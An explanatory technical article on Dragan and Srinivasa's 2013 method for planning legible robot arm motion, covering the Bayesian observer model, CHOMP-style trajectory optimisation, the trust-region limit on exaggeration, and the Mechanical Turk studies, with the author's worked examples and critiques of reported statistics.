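# Generating Legible Motion: Dragan and Srinivasa's method for planning robot movements that reveal their goal

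## Legible and predictable motion: the ideas and tools in place by early 2013

In robotics, legible motion is motion that lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently. It matters mostly where people and robots share a workspace, because a person who can tell what the robot is about to do can work around it. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, then at Carnegie Mellon University, published a method for planning such motion in June 2013. The method drew on two definitions, a theory from psychology, and an existing motion planner, all of which they already had a few months earlier.

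Their running example is a robot and a person clearing a table together. Two objects remain, close together, and the robot's arm starts to move. If the person can tell early which object the hand is heading for, they can pick up the other one. If the hand travels straight toward the object on the right, it could be going to either one for much of the way. Swinging out to the right first makes the route longer but lets an onlooker discount the left-hand object almost at once.

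In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, a conference paper of March 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa called the swing to the right more legible and the straight reach more predictable. Both terms describe a trajectory, which is the robot's movement given as a configuration for each moment in time. For an arm, a configuration is its set of joint angles. A motion is more legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can settle on the right one sooner, having seen only the first part of the trajectory. Predictability measures how closely the whole trajectory matches what an observer would imagine if told the goal in advance.

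Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) use handwriting to distinguish "predictable" from "legible" in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, the longer journal account of the work. People write a diary in their usual hand, with little effort, but take more care over a note that somebody else has to read. A friend who opened the diary would expect the usual scrawl, which makes it predictable even though it is less legible than the note.

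Much of the earlier robotics literature assumed that predictable motion was also legible. This is true when there is only one object on the table, because people expect a straight reach toward it and no other goal explains that motion. The assumption fails when two objects are side by side, because the second goal explains the first part of the straight reach nearly as well as the true one does. Some groups relied on the assumption and tried to make robots more legible by making them more predictable, for example by having them learn from human demonstrations. In 2013, Lichtenthäler and Kirsch made matching people's expectations part of their definition of legibility. Other groups kept the robot's movements where the person could see them, or borrowed devices from animation such as anticipation, a preparatory movement before the main one.

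### Inferring goals from actions

Dragan and her co-authors took the two directions of inference from psychology, where Gergely Csibra and György Gergely had distinguished "action-to-goal" from "goal-to-action" inference in a 2007 paper. Legible motion supports action-to-goal inference, as when someone sees a man pouring coffee beans into a grinder and infers that he will end up with a cup of coffee. Predictable motion supports goal-to-action inference, as when someone who knows that the man wants coffee predicts that he will pour beans into the grinder.

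Csibra and Gergely explained both inferences by the principle of rational action, which holds that people expect an agent to reach its goal efficiently, given the situation. By assuming efficiency, an observer can predict the action from a known goal or infer the goal from an observed action. Dragan's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reviews the evidence, much of which comes from infants. Very young infants show surprise when an action is an inefficient way to reach a goal, and they more readily imitate actions that look intentional than ones that look accidental. The most relevant result for robotics is probably from Kamewari and colleagues, who reported in 2005 that six-and-a-half-month-old infants attribute goals to a humanoid robot's motion as well as to a person's.

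To use the principle in a planner, the authors had to turn efficiency into a number. They assumed that the observer has some cost in mind and expects the robot to keep it low. This expected cost, C, is a functional, a rule that assigns a number to a whole trajectory. The most predictable trajectory to a goal is then the one with the lowest C, and the predictability score exp(−C[ξ]) falls from 1 toward 0 as the cost of the trajectory ξ rises. Their standard choice was the squared velocity added up over the movement:

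C[ξ] = ½ ∫ ‖ξ′(t)‖² dt

The trajectory that minimises this cost has zero acceleration throughout, so it is a straight line at constant speed. The model therefore assumes that an observer expects the robot to go directly to the object.

An observer can use the same cost function to infer a goal. If the movement so far would be a wasteful way to reach the left-hand object but a reasonable way to reach the right-hand one, the right-hand one becomes more probable. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum modelled how people understand actions in a similar way in 2009, as planning run in reverse. Dragan points out that conveying a goal differs from inferring one. An observer compares goals for a given trajectory, whereas a robot conveying its goal has to compare trajectories for that goal, and the most probable trajectory may not be the one that best distinguishes the goal from the others. People also seem to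 adjust their movements to make their goals clearer. Research on joint action describes exaggerated movement as a "coordination smoother" that makes a partner easier to follow.

However, C describes what the observer expects, and the principle of rational action does not specify what people consider efficient for a machine they have never seen move. This turned out to be the model's weak point in testing.

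### The March 2013 study

The hypothesis was that, for at least one task, one trajectory is more predictable and another is more legible. The task was to reach for the right-hand one of two objects placed close together. Three characters performed it: a point robot, shown as a dot moving across a screen; HERB, the two-armed mobile robot in the authors' laboratory; and a human actor. For each character, the authors designed two reaches by hand, one with a higher predictability score and the other with a higher legibility score. The differences were modest for HERB, whose more predictable reach scored 0.54 for predictability against 0.42 for the other, and whose more legible reach scored 0.67 for legibility against 0.63.

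They tried to make the path of the hand the only thing that differed. HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements were the same in both videos, and the human actor's head was out of the frame so that viewers could not follow the eyes. They recruited 432 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and dropped the answers of anyone who failed a simple attention check.

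Separate groups of participants judged legibility and predictability. For legibility, each person watched one video and stopped it as soon as they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a correct one scored more the earlier it came. Guessing at a random moment would average 2.5. The legible reaches averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73. The difference was statistically significant (F(1,241) = 5.62, p = .019), but the choice of trajectory accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores (η² = .02).

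This scoring treats a person who guessed wrong as though they would have stayed wrong to the end. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore also estimated the probability of a correct guess at each moment, assuming that it started at one half for everyone and reached one when the hand arrived. The legible reach scored higher throughout on this measure too. The advantage was clear for the point robot and HERB but weaker for the human actor, whose viewers were mostly right but answered late. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations of human movement that a small oddity makes them less confident.

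For predictability, participants saw the character in its starting position, imagined the reach they expected and drew it. They then watched both videos for that character and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched. Overall they gave the predictable reaches ratings 0.8 points higher (F(1,310) = 21.88, p < .001), again with a small effect size (η² = .02). The average hides a good deal, because the result depended strongly on the character:

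| Character | Did viewers find the "predictable" reach more predictable? |
|---|---|
| Point robot | Yes (adjusted p < .001) |
| Human | Reported as yes, but with an adjusted p of 0.28 |
| HERB | No; the legible reach did as well or better |

For the human actor, the 2014 article reports a p-value of 0.28, well above the usual threshold of .05, yet counts the result as support for the hypothesis. Dragan repeats both the figure and the conclusion in the thesis. A misplaced decimal point would explain the discrepancy, since 0.028 would be significant, but neither text makes that correction. The participants' drawings do favor the hypothesis, since most people expected the human hand to move in a straight line. Still, only the point robot's result is secure as printed.

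The model poorly predicted how people expected HERB to move. Their drawings were split between straight lines and curves that looked more like the legible reach. To find out why, the authors asked five people without a technical background how they thought HERB would move, and got five different answers. One thought HERB would reach from the right because its hand was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object. Another also expected it to come from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a person. A third thought HERB was too stiff for a natural reach and would move one joint at a time, tracing two straight segments. The fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth expected it to push against the other object as a prop.

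Five interviews cannot show how common any of these expectations is, but they suggest that there was no single correct C and that a predictable robot may have to adapt to the person watching it. Some of the disagreement may reflect unfamiliarity. In a later online follow-up with 16 people, Dragan first showed a video of HERB reaching for an object somewhere else, and 70% then picked the straight reach as closer to what they expected. The follow-up is best read as a hint, because the thesis reports p = .0251, which is hard to reconcile with the sample size: 11 choices out of 16, the count nearest to 70%, would give a one-sided p of about .11.

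Dragan and Srinivasa describe the results as partial support for their formalism, which seems fair. The study shows that legibility and predictability can differ, at least for the point robot. It used only one scene and one pair of reaches per character, so it provides much less evidence about whether the legibility score ranks trajectories correctly in general.

### CHOMP, a planner that improves whole trajectories

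The researchers made the reaches in the study by hand. A robot at a real table would have to plan its own, and the laboratory already had a suitable tool. *CHOMP*, a 2009 paper by Ratliff, Zucker, Bagnell and Srinivasa, describes a motion planner whose name stands for Covariant Hamiltonian Optimization for Motion Planning. Many planners of the time searched for a collision-free path by random sampling and then smoothed it. CHOMP starts from a complete trajectory, often a straight line that passes through obstacles, and improves all of it in small steps.

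The trajectory is a list of waypoints, each a full configuration of the robot, between a fixed start and a fixed end. A cost U assigns a single number to the whole list. One part of U grows when the motion is jerky, and the other grows when any part of the robot's body comes close to an obstacle. The gradient ∇U gives, for every waypoint, the direction in which the cost rises fastest, so moving the other way lowers it. At each step CHOMP looks for a new trajectory that lowers the cost, as estimated from the gradient, without straying far from the current one. It minimises

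U(ξ) + ∇Uᵀ(ξ_new − ξ) + (η/2) (ξ_new − ξ)ᵀ M (ξ_new − ξ)

Setting the derivative with respect to ξ_new to zero gives the update:

ξ_new = ξ − (1/η) M⁻¹ ∇U

The number η sets how heavily movement is penalised, so a larger η means a smaller step. The matrix M determines which changes count as large. If M is the identity matrix, each waypoint moves independently, and an obstacle that touches the path at one point puts a kink in it there. CHOMP instead uses an M that adds up the squared differences between the shifts of neighbouring waypoints, so moving one waypoint alone counts as a larger change than moving it together with its neighbours.

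In a small example, three movable waypoints lie between fixed ends, with one coordinate each, and the rows of M are (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2). If the gradient calls for moving only the middle waypoint, by one unit, the identity matrix gives shifts of 0, 1 and 0. Multiplying by M⁻¹ instead gives ½, 1 and ½, so each neighbour moves half as far as the middle waypoint and the path bends into a tent shape. This happens because multiplying by M gives the acceleration at each waypoint, with its sign reversed, and M⁻¹ undoes that operation. Each column of M⁻¹ is therefore a shift with no acceleration except at one waypoint, so it rises in a straight line to that waypoint and falls in a straight line after it. Dragan compares the trajectory to an elastic band, where pulling one point moves the rest.

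The choice of M made a large difference on a robot arm. Ratliff and colleagues planned between every pair of 15 arm positions typical of household tasks, which gave 105 problems. CHOMP found collision-free trajectories for 99 of them. When they replaced M with the identity matrix, the planner could not move the trajectory away from the obstacles.

CHOMP and any method built on it can get stuck at a solution that is merely better than its neighbours, because CHOMP only improves the trajectory it starts from. In Dragan's later tests on 170 problems of grasping among clutter, CHOMP solved about 75% within 20 seconds, while a standard random-sampling planner solved 90%, though CHOMP's paths were shorter.

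The update works for any functional U with a usable gradient, not only one based on smoothness and obstacles, and changing the sign of the step makes it maximise U instead of minimising it. Dragan and Srinivasa state in *Trajectory Optimization for Predictable and Legible Motion*, a short workshop abstract from 2013, that techniques like CHOMP's could optimise a trajectory for predictability or legibility, given C.

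By March 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa could score the legibility of a finished trajectory, essentially by averaging the modelled probability of the true goal over the movement, with more weight on the early part. But they could still produce a legible trajectory only by designing one and checking its score. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), they set out to generate such trajectories directly, which required the gradient of the legibility score.

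## The June 2013 method: modelling the observer and raising the legibility score

To raise the legibility score by gradient steps, Dragan and Srinivasa needed a formula for the probability that an observer assigns to each goal partway through a movement. They already had one from their work on assistive teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot arm through an imperfect interface and the robot tries to guess what the person wants so that it can help. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) studied how the robot could make that guess. In the method they presented in June 2013 at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in Berlin, the robot instead assumes that the person watching it infers goals in this way, and it plans its movement to guide that inference toward its actual goal.

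### The observer model

The derivation starts from the expected cost C. An observer would hardly be astonished by a path slightly longer than the cheapest one. Dragan expresses this by supposing that the observer expects a certain average cost. Many probability distributions over trajectories have that average, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the one that assumes the least beyond it:

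P(ξ) ∝ exp(−λC[ξ])

The positive number λ sets how strongly the observer expects efficient motion. Dragan absorbs it into C, which leaves P(ξ) ∝ exp(−C[ξ]). Each extra unit of cost then divides a trajectory's probability by about 2.7.

Suppose the observer has watched the robot move from the start S to a configuration Q. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal G:

P(G | ξ_S→Q) ∝ P(ξ_S→Q | G) P(G)

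P(G) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the robot moves, which can be the same for every goal if the observer knows nothing else. The other factor is the probability of seeing this opening if G is the goal. It equals the share of all trajectories from S to G, weighted by their probability, that begin with the observed piece:

P(ξ_S→Q | G) = exp(−C[ξ_S→Q]) · ∫ exp(−C[ξ_Q→G]) / ∫ exp(−C[ξ_S→G])

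The integral in the numerator covers every trajectory from Q to G, and the one in the denominator covers every trajectory from S to G. The probability can be split this way only if a trajectory's cost is the sum of the costs of its parts.

The integrals are the hard part. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, note that an exact method is practical in two dimensions, where Ziebart and colleagues had used it in 2009 to predict where pedestrians were heading, but becomes intractable for a robot arm. They turned instead to Laplace's method, which approximates an integral by the height of the function's peak times a factor for the peak's width. The peak here is the cheapest trajectory. The width depends on the Hessian of C, the matrix of its second derivatives. If C is quadratic, as the squared-velocity cost is, the Hessian does not depend on where the goal lies, so the width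 factor is the same for all goals and drops out when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. (For a quadratic C the method is in fact exact.) Each integral leaves behind only the cost of its cheapest trajectory, which is the value function V_G:

P(G | ξ_S→Q) ∝ exp(−C[ξ_S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) · P(G)

The formula compares two costs: the lowest cost of a trajectory to G that begins with the observed piece, and the lowest cost of any trajectory to G. A goal loses probability when the first is much larger than the second, even assuming the robot heads straight there from now on.

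Dragan and Srinivasa's conference paper has a misprint here, defining V_G(q) as the lowest cost of getting from S to q. Under that definition, V_G(q) would be the same for every goal, and the observer would learn nothing from watching the robot. Their journal article gives the correct definition, the lowest cost of getting from q to G.

The formula also simplifies further than the authors' final version of it suggests. The cost already spent, C[ξ_S→Q], appears in the expression for every goal, so it cancels:

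P(G | ξ_S→Q) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) P(G)

The modelled observer's beliefs depend only on the robot's start and present position, so they end up the same whether the robot goes directly to Q or wanders there. Work on goal recognition, the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour, contains the same simplification. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) describes a formula by Masters and Sardiña that uses only the first and last observations. *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) credits Masters with showing that the last observation is enough in path planning, but averages over the whole sequence to be less sensitive to noise and outliers.

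The cancellation makes the calculation much easier, but it is a doubtful account of how people judge movement. In this model, a detour that would be wasteful for every goal does not lower the observer's confidence, though people presumably notice when a robot wanders.

### The legibility score and its gradient

For a movement of duration T toward the true goal G_R, the legibility score is

Legibility[ξ] = ∫ P(G_R | ξ_S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

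The weight f falls steadily from T at the start to zero at the end, and dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1. The score was still in use in 2026, when Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues began from the same C, observer model and weighting in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*.

The planner needs the functional gradient of this score, the counterpart of ∇U in CHOMP. Because the probability at time t depends only on the position at time t, shifting one point leaves the probabilities at all other moments alone, and ordinary differentiation is enough. Writing P(G) at ξ(t) for the observer's current probability of G, the result is

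∇Legibility(t) = [f(t) / ∫ f] · P(G_R at ξ(t)) · Σ_G P(G at ξ(t)) · [V′_G(ξ(t)) − V′_GR(ξ(t))]

V′_G is the gradient of the value function, the direction in which the remaining cost to G rises fastest. (The compact version in Dragan's thesis prints the first probability as if the observer had seen the whole movement; differentiating the score gives the probability at ξ(t), as here.)

The method moves each point of the trajectory to lower the remaining cost to the true goal and raise the remaining cost to the others. It weights each rival goal in proportion to how probable the observer currently finds it, so a goal the observer has already dismissed has almost no influence on the motion.

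The planner starts from the most predictable trajectory and repeats the step

ξ_new = ξ + (1/η) M⁻¹ ∇Legibility

This is CHOMP's update with the sign reversed. C is again the squared-velocity cost, and its Hessian serves as M. With this C, V_G and its gradient have closed formulas, so each step is very fast to compute. The published plots use tiny steps and run to 100,000 iterations, but Dragan reports that a few iterations are enough with a larger step size.

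### A worked example with two goals

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the papers. They take V_G(q) = ½|q − G|², which is the lowest squared-velocity cost of getting from q to G in one unit of time. The start is S = (0, 0), the true goal is G_R = (1, 3), the other object is at G_O = (−1, 3), and the two are equally likely beforehand. Substituting these into the observer model gives the log-odds of the true goal, the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the other:

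log-odds = (Q − S) · (G_R − G_O)

Since G_R − G_O = (2, 0), the log-odds are twice the distance the robot has moved to the right. Moving forward does not change them, because it brings the robot closer to both objects without favouring either. The table compares three positions halfway up the scene. The last column gives the product of the two goals' probabilities, which determines the strength of the gradient at that point before the weighting by f.

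| Position | Log-odds | Probability of the true goal | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.5), on the straight path | 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| (3, 1.5) | 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 |

The path bends sideways because of the bracket in the gradient. Since V′_G(q) = q − G, the bracket equals G_R − G_O wherever the robot is. The forward part of the pull toward the right-hand object cancels the equal backward part of the push away from the left-hand object, leaving only movement to the right.

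In one step from the straight path, with three movable waypoints at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way, the pushes on the waypoints are in the ratio 1 : 0.56 : 0.21. They shrink because the weight f declines and the observer grows more certain as the hand nears the object. Multiplying the pushes by M⁻¹, with the three-waypoint M from the explanation of CHOMP, gives shifts in the ratio 0.93 : 1 : 0.59. These bend the straight line into a smooth curve to the right that is fuller in its first half. If the movement takes one unit of time, the straight path has a legibility score of 0.65 and a cost of 5. A parabolic curve through (1.5, 1.5) raises the score to 0.84 and the cost to about 7.7.

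Exaggeration is one of the twelve classic principles of Disney animation. The exaggeration in the planned motion comes from a cost function, Bayes' rule and the instruction to make the true goal probable early. Dragan and Srinivasa stress that they gave the planner no notion of exaggeration.

The illustration also shows a flaw. When the hand arrives at G_R, the modelled probability is 0.88, lower than at (1.5, 1.5). No real observer would become less sure on arrival. This happens because V_G, as the papers write it, depends only on position. Under the squared-velocity cost, covering a distance d in a time τ has a cost of at least d²/2τ, so the cost of switching to the wrong object rises as time runs out. A value function that included the time left would bring the probability to 1 at the end.

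### How the scene changes the motion

Dragan and Srinivasa used the planner to study how the layout of a scene affects the most legible path. The log-odds formula explains much of what they found. The planner exaggerated more when the two candidate goals were closer together. In the illustration, halving the gap between the objects lowers the probability halfway along the straight path from 0.73 to 0.56. To reach 0.95 at that height, the hand would have to swing out 3 units instead of 1.5.

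Shrinking the whole scene had a similar effect. Dragan and Srinivasa explain that in a small scene the robot could still turn to the other object with little extra movement, so the observer has less reason to rule it out. This matches the formula, since halving the scene halves both the sideways movement and the gap between the objects, which reduces the log-odds to a quarter.

Measuring the same table in centimetres instead of metres would multiply every squared-velocity cost by 10,000 and make the modelled observer far more certain, unless the multiplier λ, which was folded into C, were reduced to compensate. How much a robot should exaggerate in a real room therefore depends on λ as well as on the shape of C, and somebody has to fit λ to people's behaviour.

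With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because any swing to the side makes one of the outer goals more probable. If the illustration had an additional goal at (0, 3) and that were the true one, the pushes away from its two neighbours would be equal and opposite. The gradient would then be zero along the straight line, where the observer assigns each goal a probability of one third. A swing of one unit to the right would lower the middle goal's probability to 0.24 and raise the right-hand goal's to 0.67. At least under this model, some scenes contain ambiguity that no reaching movement can remove.

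The weighting f shifts the exaggeration earlier or later in the movement. Dragan compares an exponentially decaying f to the discount factor in sequential decision problems, which makes later rewards worth less. In the extreme case, all the weight falls on the first moments and the robot signals at the beginning. An animator elsewhere in the thesis used the same strategy.

People expect a robot to keep clear of obstacles, so C has to include a penalty for coming close to them. Dragan and Srinivasa tried this with CHOMP's cost function. The legible path moved much nearer to the obstacle than the predictable one, because moving to that side made it clearer which of the two goals the robot was heading for. This fits the model. Passing close to the obstacle raises the cost of the path so far, but that cost cancels, and the gradient depends only on differences between the remaining costs to the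 goals. The result also shows that legible motion is not just obstacle avoidance, though a hand swinging away from the object it isn't reaching for might suggest that. For planning among obstacles, Dragan's thesis adds a separate obstacle term to the quantity being optimised, so that the robot's own safety does not depend on the observer model.

Like CHOMP, the planner can get stuck in a local optimum. If C has several local minima, as it usually does with obstacles, different starting trajectories can lead to different final ones. Even with a quadratic V_G, the probability of the true goal is a ratio of sums of bell-shaped functions, which can have more than one peak. Starting from the most predictable trajectory is sensible, but Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that it may lead to an inferior solution.

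### A seven-joint arm

All of these examples are two-dimensional. To show that the method also works in higher dimensions, Dragan and Srinivasa applied it to a robot arm with seven joints reaching for one of two objects. They used the same C, computed on the joint angles. The value function still has a closed formula, so the optimisation ran in real time. Over 40 iterations, the hand's path bent outward much as the point robot's had, and it resembled the manually designed legible reach that viewers had understood sooner in the March study.

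Dragan and Srinivasa advise taking this result "with a grain of salt", because nobody knows which C people expect of such an arm. The lowest-cost movement under their C is a straight line in the space of joint angles, but the hand may trace a different shape in the room. On an arm less like a human one, such a movement could be far from what people expect. Observers may also watch the elbow or the angle of the wrist. The demonstration shows that the computation is feasible, but the only evidence that people would find the result legible is that it resembles an earlier motion.

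Dragan and Srinivasa suggest several ways to find a better C. If people expect human-like motion, it could come from animation or biomechanics. The observer could also demonstrate the movements they expect, and the robot could use inverse optimal control to look for a cost function that explains them. Extending this technique to many dimensions was an open problem in 2013. Dragan and Srinivasa also suggest that people could learn a particular C by getting used to the robot. The five people interviewed about HERB had five different expectations, so it seems unavoidable that either the robot or its observers will have to adapt. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a shift in later research from cost functions designed by hand to legibility learned from data.

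Their other reservation concerns V_G, the lowest remaining cost to reach goal G. The planner needs this value and its gradient for every candidate goal at every waypoint. With the squared-velocity cost, both have a simple formula. Once obstacles matter, there is generally no such formula, and the planner would have to solve a separate motion-planning problem for each value again after every step.

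An approximation is the obvious remedy, and Dragan and Srinivasa point out that it only has to preserve the effect on legibility, not the costs themselves. Leaving out whole components of C might therefore make little difference. The observer model supports this, because an error that changes V_G(S) − V_G(Q) by the same amount for every goal cancels, just as the spent cost does. Only errors that favour one goal over another affect the result. Dragan and Srinivasa had not yet identified such an approximation for an arm moving among obstacles.

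## Limiting exaggeration, and the tests with viewers

Dragan and Srinivasa found that their planner could exaggerate without limit. With two goals and the squared-velocity cost, the gradient at every point of the trajectory points along G_R − G_O, directly away from the wrong object. The gradient shrinks as the modelled observer grows more certain, but it reaches zero only when the wrong goal has zero probability. That would take an infinitely wide swing at infinite cost, so the planner can always improve a finite trajectory by exaggerating it further.

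In the two-goal example, a wider detour makes the goal clearer but raises the cost of the movement. Suppose the robot passes through one of the three midpoints at half time and moves in a straight line at constant speed before and after it. The total cost is 5 on the straight path, 7 through (1.5, 1.5) and 17.5 through (3, 1.5). The smaller detour adds 2 units of cost and raises the modelled probability of the true goal at the midpoint from 0.73 to 0.95. Going out to (3, 1.5) adds another 10.5 units but raises the probability by less than 0.05 more. Under this model, an observer who knew the goal would find the widest path about 270,000 times less probable than the straight one, but an observer who didn't know the goal would be 99.8% sure of it halfway through the movement.

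The planner changes the path more slowly as it goes, because the gradient shrinks exponentially with distance, but it does not stop. Adding the remaining time to the value function would not help, because the log-odds would still rise without limit as the hand moved to the right. The problem does not arise in every scene. When the target is the middle of three goals in a row, for example, the straight path already has a gradient of zero.

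Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the problem to the observer model, which assumes that a viewer always chooses among the listed goals, however odd the movement. A real person might think that the robot is pursuing a goal not on the list, or that it is malfunctioning. For the latter possibility, they cite a 2010 study by Short and colleagues of people interacting with a cheating robot.

### The trust region

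Their remedy was to let the planner search only where they expected the model to hold, by capping the expected cost:

C[ξ] ≤ β

Dragan and Srinivasa call the trajectories within this cap a trust region. The cap limits the final trajectory, however many steps the planner takes. In numerical optimisation, the term usually means a limit on each step, because a local approximation is reliable only nearby. In the example, a two-piece path with its midpoint s units to the right of the straight one has a cost of 5 + 2s². A cap of 7 therefore allows a swing of up to one unit, and doubling the swing quadruples the extra cost.

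At each step the planner replaces C with its linear approximation around the current trajectory:

C[ξ] + ∇Cᵀ(ξ_new − ξ) ≤ β

If the ordinary step satisfies this condition, the planner takes it. Otherwise the new trajectory has to lie exactly on the limit, and the method of Lagrange multipliers gives

ξ_new = ξ + (1/η) M⁻¹ (∇Legibility − λ∇C)

The planner moves as if it were maximising Legibility − λC, a legibility score with a penalty for unpredictability. (This λ is not the one that Dragan folded into C.) It recalculates λ at every step so that the linearised cap holds. Once the planner has converged, λ is the rate at which the score would rise if the cap, β, were raised. A similar rate for the midpoint alone falls from about 0.02 of probability per unit of cost at (1.5, 1.5) to 0.0005 at (3, 1.5).

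Solving for λ and substituting it splits the step into three parts:

- Ascent: (1/η) M⁻¹∇Legibility, the ordinary step toward a higher score.
- Projection: −(1/η) M⁻¹∇C (∇CᵀM⁻¹∇Legibility) / (∇CᵀM⁻¹∇C), which removes the part of the ascent that would change the cost. The planner can still reshape the swing.
- Correction: −M⁻¹∇C (C[ξ] − β) / (∇CᵀM⁻¹∇C), which brings the trajectory back to β if its cost has strayed.

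With the squared-velocity cost, M⁻¹∇C is the difference between the current trajectory and the straight one, because M is the Hessian of C. The correction therefore shrinks the whole swing by the same factor. The parabolic curve in the example has a cost of about 7.7. With β = 7, the correction alone reduces its swing from 1 unit to 0.875 and its cost to 7.04. The cost is still slightly above 7 because the planner used a linear approximation of a curved function, and the next correction removes most of the excess.

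The constrained step came from earlier work on CHOMP. *Manipulation Planning with Goal Sets Using Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Dragan, Ratliff and Srinivasa, 2011) derived the same three parts for requirements such as ending in any one of many suitable grasps. Those requirements were equalities, which a trajectory must always satisfy, whereas the cap on C matters only once the trajectory reaches it. Dragan and colleagues also tried a penalty for missing the permitted grasps, but it tended to conflict with the obstacle cost and was difficult to tune. A fixed penalty on unpredictability might well have caused similar trouble.

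### Testing seven trajectories

If the observer model stops being accurate above some cost, legibility measured with people should rise with β and then fall. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this with a point robot heading for one of two goals. They planned a trajectory for each of six values of the cap β (10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320) and included the most predictable path, which they labelled β = 0 although its cost is not zero.

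They recruited 320 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and kept 297 responses, after dropping incomplete ones and those from people who failed an attention check. Each person watched one trajectory and stopped the video when they were confident they knew the robot's goal. The scoring was the same as in the March study. The videos were slow, lasting 28 seconds, so differences in reaction time mattered little.

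β clearly affected the scores (F(6,290) = 12.57, p < .001). Dragan and Srinivasa later gave the effect size as η² = .2, so β accounted for about a fifth of the variation, ten times the share that the choice of trajectory had explained in March. This comparison somewhat favors the planner, because this experiment used a much wider range of motion and only the point robot, whose movements the model had predicted best. Every trajectory with β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable path (p ≤ .001). Those with β of 20, 40, 80 and 320 were also significantly more legible than the one with β = 10.

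The mean score was highest with a cap of 40, but the predicted decline at higher caps was not statistically significant. Dragan and Srinivasa report that the drop from 40 to 320 was significantly smaller than 2.81 points (t(84) = 1.67, p = .05), on a plot whose axis runs from 15 to 27. A large drop is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. No two caps of 20 or more differed significantly, so the results look like a rise followed by a plateau and don't establish 40 as a threshold.

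To explain why the score had not declined as expected, Dragan and Srinivasa looked at when people had stopped the videos. According to the conference paper, viewers of the widest swings either guessed at the beginning or waited until the end. According to the text of the 2014 article, a large majority stopped at the beginning, though a figure caption repeats the earlier description. In both accounts, few people stopped in the middle, so the score could not show whether that part of the movement had become confusing.

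A person working beside a robot keeps watching it after guessing its goal. Even if they name the right object within the first few seconds, they may lose confidence in that guess if the hand continues to drift away.

### The follow-up study

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore ran a second study with 90 people, using only the trajectories for β = 0, 40 and 320. This time everyone saw the first half of the movement. They then named the goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and rated how strongly they believed the robot was heading for neither goal. In the combined confidence measure, a confident wrong answer counted against the trajectory.

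Confidence differed between the groups (F(2,84) = 3.64, p = .03) and was highest at β = 40. For what appears to be the comparison between β = 40 and β = 320, the paper reports a significant difference, with t(57) = 2.43 and p = 0.45. That p-value cannot be right, because this t corresponds to a p of about .02. Adjusting for comparisons among three groups, as Dragan and Srinivasa did in the main experiment, would raise it to a little under .05, so they may have meant .045. The 2014 article and Dragan's thesis also give 0.45.

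The clearest result is that viewers believed much less strongly at 40 than at 320 that the robot was heading for neither goal (t(57) = 5.7, p < .001). The gap is roughly one and a half standard deviations if the groups were about equal in size. The question may have suggested the idea to viewers, but everyone answered it, so that would not explain the difference between the groups.

Success rates were also highest at 40, although the paper contains no separate test of them. The plot of success rates starts at 80%, which suggests that most people named the right goal even at 320. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that very unpredictable motion can leave observers unable to predict the goal accurately and confidently, but the evidence for the loss of confidence is stronger than the evidence for the loss of accuracy.

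The evidence that some exaggeration helps is much stronger than the evidence for an upper limit. The evidence for a limit comes from a second measure, which Dragan and Srinivasa adopted after the first showed no significant decline, and from a single scene with one dot moving across a screen. The follow-up tested no values between 40 and 320, so it cannot show where confidence starts to fall.

Other experiments suggest that people tolerate very inefficient motion. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* describes a 2018 study by Berkovitz in which people often recognised goals quickly and correctly from motion that was far from optimal, and were slower to recognise the goals of optimal motion. This fits the plateau in the main experiment, though it does not rule out a limit at greater exaggeration.

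### An observer who considers "something else"

The cap keeps the planner away from trajectories where the observer model probably fails, but Dragan and Srinivasa concede that it does not fix the model. In her 2015 thesis, Dragan defends the cap as an approximation of a better model, in which the observer also considers that the robot may be doing "something else". The cap stops that hypothesis from becoming too probable.

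The hypothesis needs a formula of its own. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, supply one by assuming that an unknown kind of agent is equally likely to do anything, so every behaviour gets the same small likelihood. Let w be that likelihood times the prior of "something else", divided by the prior of a single goal. If all the goals have equal priors, the observer formula becomes

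P(G_R | ξ_S→Q) = exp(V_GR(S) − V_GR(Q)) / [Σ_G exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) + w · exp(C[ξ_S→Q])]

The factor exp(−C[ξ_S→Q]) no longer cancels, because the term for "something else" does not contain it. Dividing every term by this factor removes it from the others and leaves exp(C[ξ_S→Q]) in the "something else" term. The cost of the path so far now counts against all the listed goals, so a robot that wanders makes the observer doubt that it is heading for any of them.

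The table applies this to the two-goal example, with w = 0.01 chosen for illustration.

| Position at half time | Cost so far | True goal, original model | True goal, extended model | "Something else" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.002 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| (3, 1.5) | 11.25 | 0.998 | 0.008 | 0.99 |

The extra hypothesis barely affects how well the moderate swing reveals the goal, but it makes the wide swing useless. A planner with this observer model would not need a separate limit on exaggeration.

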